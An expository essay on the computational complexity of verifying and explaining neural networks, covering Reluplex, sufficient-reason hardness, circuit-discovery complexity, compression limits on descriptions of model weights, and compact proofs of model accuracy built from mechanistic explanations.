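Some transformers are small enough to check on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running one model on all of them took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations, which a machine doing a trillion per second would finish in under three minutes. The researchers chose four numbers because checking every input would have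 been infeasible with five. Checking a language model on every possible input of even ten tokens would take far too much computation.

The checker also needs a property that a computer can test, such as "the model never gives this token a probability above 1 per cent". To check that a model is honest, someone would first have to define honesty precisely enough for a computer to test.

### Checking a property of a network

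If trying every input costs too much, there may be a cleverer method. Complexity theorists study how quickly the cost of the best method grows with the size of the problem, and they sort problems into classes:

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly |
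| coNP | Every "no" answer has such a proof |
| Σ₂ᵖ | They would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step |
| #P | They ask how many valid proofs an NP problem has |

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

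*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain other limits is NP-complete. For example, one might want to know whether any position of a nearby aircraft could make the network give the wrong advice.

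One half of the proof is easy. If such an input exists, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, so the problem is in NP. For the other half, they turned a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can test the condition "a or b or c":

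y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

If all three terms in a condition are 0, y is 0. If any of them is 1, y is 1. The term "not c" is computed as 1 − c. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A final neuron adds up the results for all n conditions, so it can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

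The question is decidable even though these networks take real numbers as inputs, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we assume one of these two states for every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and a standard method can determine whether a suitable input exists. With n ReLUs, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations to check.

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Their program still proved several properties, including that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. It avoided checking most of the combinations because it assumed a state for a ReLU only when it could not make progress otherwise, and many ReLUs were irrelevant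 to the property being checked. Language models are much harder to verify because even the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, and the questions people want to ask about its text are hard to express as numerical constraints.

### Finding the reasons for one decision

An explanation of a single decision might identify parts of the input that were enough to determine it, called a *sufficient reason*. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give the example of a journal's software that rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason because the software would reject any paper with both, whatever else it contained. The paper compares three kinds of model that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer: decision diagrams, which generalise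 decision trees; perceptrons, which check whether one weighted sum reaches a threshold; and multi-layer ReLU networks.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does this set of inputs fix the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
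| Do any k or fewer inputs fix the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The third question is so hard for networks because it involves one search inside another. With 100 inputs, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. To confirm that just one of these sets is a sufficient reason, a naive program would have to try all 2⁹⁰ ways of filling in the other 90 inputs.

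These results support the common belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. But the last row shows that a question can be hard to answer even for a perceptron, one of the simplest models. The computational difficulty of answering a question is therefore a poor measure of whether people understand the model, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

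### Finding the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. Transformers contain these perceptrons, so the results also matter for anyone searching for circuits among a transformer's neurons.

The main problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the network's output by itself. If the circuit only has to match the network on one given input, the problem is NP-complete, and a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. If it has to match on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and checking a proposed circuit requires another search. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can even guarantee a circuit close to the smallest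 size, under any of the five definitions of "close" examined. Counting the circuits that match on one input is #P-complete, so the exhaustive counts of rival explanations that researchers made for tiny XOR networks are probably infeasible for large ones.

Some related problems can be solved quickly. A program can find every neuron that is above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another by running the network and checking the activations. It can also quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would stop it from doing so.

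A binary search will find a circuit that works but fails if one particular neuron is switched off. The search starts with the full network, which gives the right output, and an empty circuit, which normally doesn't. The program puts the neurons in some order and switches off the first half. If the output is still right, it switches off more, and otherwise it switches some back on. It repeats this until it has a working circuit and a failing one that differ by a single neuron. For 36,864 neurons this takes about 16 tests. The working circuit may still contain thousands of neurons it does not need.

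Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search programs are solving this easier task when they appear to solve the harder one. ACDC, which Makou and colleagues used, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general. This would help explain why such programs perform very differently across tasks and settings, and why their circuits often include unnecessary parts.

### Does worst-case hardness affect trained networks?

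A hardness proof shows that no fast method works for *every* network. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and training might never produce anything like them. The proofs also describe how the required computation grows with network size, so they do not show that any particular model is hard to explain. The collision-avoidance networks were much easier to check than the worst case.

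Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, since a better method might succeed. However, nobody has shown that large language models have such a structure.

Changing the question can help more than hoping for an easy network. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, replaced the demand that certain inputs *always* fix a decision with a required probability, and looked at averages over a dataset as well as single decisions. Suppose, as a toy example, that a bank's model rejects only applicants who have debts and no job, and that all four combinations are equally common. One applicant has debts and a job, so the model approves the loan. The table shows how likely another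 applicant who shares the listed facts is to get the same decision:

| Facts held fixed | For this applicant | Averaged over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Debts | 50% | 75% |
| Debts and job | 100% | 100% |

For the single applicant, adding a fact can lower the probability, so a program cannot tell from one removal what a larger removal would do. But adding a fact never lowers the average, so the program can start with all the facts and try removing them one at a time. Once no single removal leaves the average high enough, no larger removal will either.

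Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any fixed dataset, an explanation with no unnecessary facts can be found in polynomial time, even for neural networks. A fast method can also find an explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, the corresponding problems remain NP-hard. However, the explanation describes the model's behaviour only on the dataset, so it would not reveal a rare failure outside it.

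Explaining a decision can become harder when only realistic inputs are considered. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of a 0 from images of a 1. A program can quickly find a set of pixels that fixes the tree's decision whatever values the other pixels take, and from which no pixel can be dropped. If the other pixels have to complete a realistic digit, the program also needs a model that recognises realistic digits. When that model is a neural network, the problem becomes NP-hard. Text presents the same difficulty, because recognising sensible strings of tokens is itself a task for a language model.

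### How short can a complete description be?

Another limit would remain even if searching cost nothing. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten a string by more than k bits, someone needs a description of at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of those is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. The argument holds for any language, including English and mathematics, because it depends only on the number of descriptions.

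The length of the shortest description of a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it for every string. Someone who has found a short description of a model therefore has no general way to prove that a shorter one does not exist. (If descriptions also have to run within a time limit, a program could try them all, at a hopeless cost.)

A model with seven billion weights at four bits each occupies 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. This file size proves only that an exact description of the model needs no more than 3.5 gigabytes plus a short program. If the bits were random, the chance of shortening them by even 100 bits would be less than one in 10³⁰, but this counting argument does not show that the file is incompressible, because trained weights are not random. For a reader who already has the training text, the training program and its random seed would be a far shorter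 description. Different files can also define the same function, because reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, does not change the output.

A lower limit requires evidence of how much irregular information the weights contain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small GPT-style transformers on random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, for instance, each random token carries 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, identifying it takes only 1 more bit, so the model has stored the other 10.

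As the amount of data increased, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra digits stored nothing.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models learned invented biographies. They stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data measurement with a different family of transformers and gets 0.78. The last column below extends each figure to seven billion weights, which is far more than most of these models had:

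| Stored data | Bits per weight | Total for seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.88 GB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 0.69 GB |

If a model had stored this much patternless data, any explanation that let a reader reproduce the data without the model would have to be about as long as the total in the table. Reading even 0.88 gigabytes of plain text without a break would take more than a year.

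Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on real text memorise individual texts until their capacity is full, and then memorise less as they learn general patterns. Those patterns may have short descriptions, but a great many facts, such as the birthdays of minor politicians, follow from no pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through it.

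The storage limit applies only to explanations that must reproduce every answer without the model. We can explain how a telephone directory works without reciting it, by saying that the entries are in alphabetical order and each name has a number beside it. Similarly, an explanation of a model could describe how certain layers look up a fact about a person and pass it on, and refer to the weights for the facts themselves. Gauderis and colleagues allow for such explanations by letting the reader choose how much error an explanation may have.

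The reply works less well for safety. Someone can understand how the directory works without knowing whether it contains one false number. Similarly, a correct general description of a model's memory would not reveal that the model had memorised a harmful response to one unusual phrase. An investigator would have to search the contents, which brings back the problem of how much work the search takes.

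### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a model can reduce that computation. They used 151 of their models that pick the largest of four numbers, each with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average.

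The researchers turned this account into proofs that a model's accuracy is *at least* a certain value. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. They wrote 102 versions and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
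|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best proof below cubic cost | 2 million | 70.2% |
| One of the most simplified proofs | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the largest number is 50, and the model answers correctly both when the less important positions all contain 5 and when they all contain 9, then it also answers correctly when they contain a mix of 5s and 9s. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

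Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on how large a number is and hardly on which number comes last, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group. It then has to assume the worst member of the group in every case. More generally, a proof must assume the most harmful possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out.

One trick uses knowledge of the structure to recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. When y is 1 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 2 they are 0 and 10. The true minimum is 10, but a proof that minimises each part separately gets 0, because it uses a different y for each. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move its average for each y into the first part before minimising, which gives 10. Without this trick, the guarantee falls from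 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent.

Proofs of the same length also gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This suggests grading an explanation by turning it into a proof, then checking how short the proof is and how much it guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for mechanistic explanations from any source and lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further work on it.

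The main obstacle is error with no known structure. In these models, the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention" was about 620 times stronger than the next pattern in the attention scores, so it appears to explain them almost completely. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the small errors could in theory combine very badly, so the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and useless as a guarantee.

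If 100 independent errors are each +0.1 or −0.1 at random, most of them cancel, and their sum is typically about 1. A proof that cannot show they cancel has to allow for a sum as large as 10. The gap between the typical and the worst case grows with more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel, and they suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which would be weaker than a proof.

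For a model whose mechanism can be described in two sentences, the useful proofs that take the least computation guarantee 70 per cent accuracy, while the true accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The task is artificial, and the researchers point out that their models lack MLPs and layer normalisation, both of which would make proofs harder. They also failed to find a much shorter way to verify the copying step.

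### Circuits with guarantees

A guarantee is easier to obtain if it covers fewer inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably match the full network throughout a small region around each chosen input. For an image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel has changed by more than a set amount. This set is infinite, so testing samples from it could never prove that the circuit matches the network throughout the region.

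The method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feeds both the same input. A verification program, a successor to tools like Reluplex, then checks whether any input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than an allowed amount. If the program proves that none can, the circuit is *input-robust*.

A second guarantee concerns the parts of the network outside the circuit, which researchers usually set to zero or an average. A *patching-robust* circuit still matches the network on the chosen inputs when those parts are set to any values that some input in the region would produce.

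The third guarantee is about size and comes in four strengths. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute B, A, A, (A XOR B), (A XOR B) and 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals B because the repeated components cancel.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six components |
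| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | B, A, A |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | A, (A XOR B) |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | B |

Removing both copies of A at once leaves the second example working, but removing only one makes it fail. The last two examples are both subset-minimal and share no components, so even a strong guarantee of this kind can leave more than one explanation.

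Stronger guarantees require more checks. With n components, the number of checks grows with log n for a quasi-minimal circuit and with n² for a locally minimal one. For 1,000 components, that means about ten checks for the first and up to a million for the second, and each check is itself a verification problem that may be hard.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on standard image classifiers from verification research, which are far smaller than large language models. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the input, while those found by the new method came with proofs that they would still match it after such changes.

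Extending this to text would require a different kind of region. An image can change by a tiny amount and still be an image, but nearly all points close to a token's embedding correspond to no token. A more natural region would be all the prompts that differ from a given one in two tokens. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that region contains about 475 billion prompts.
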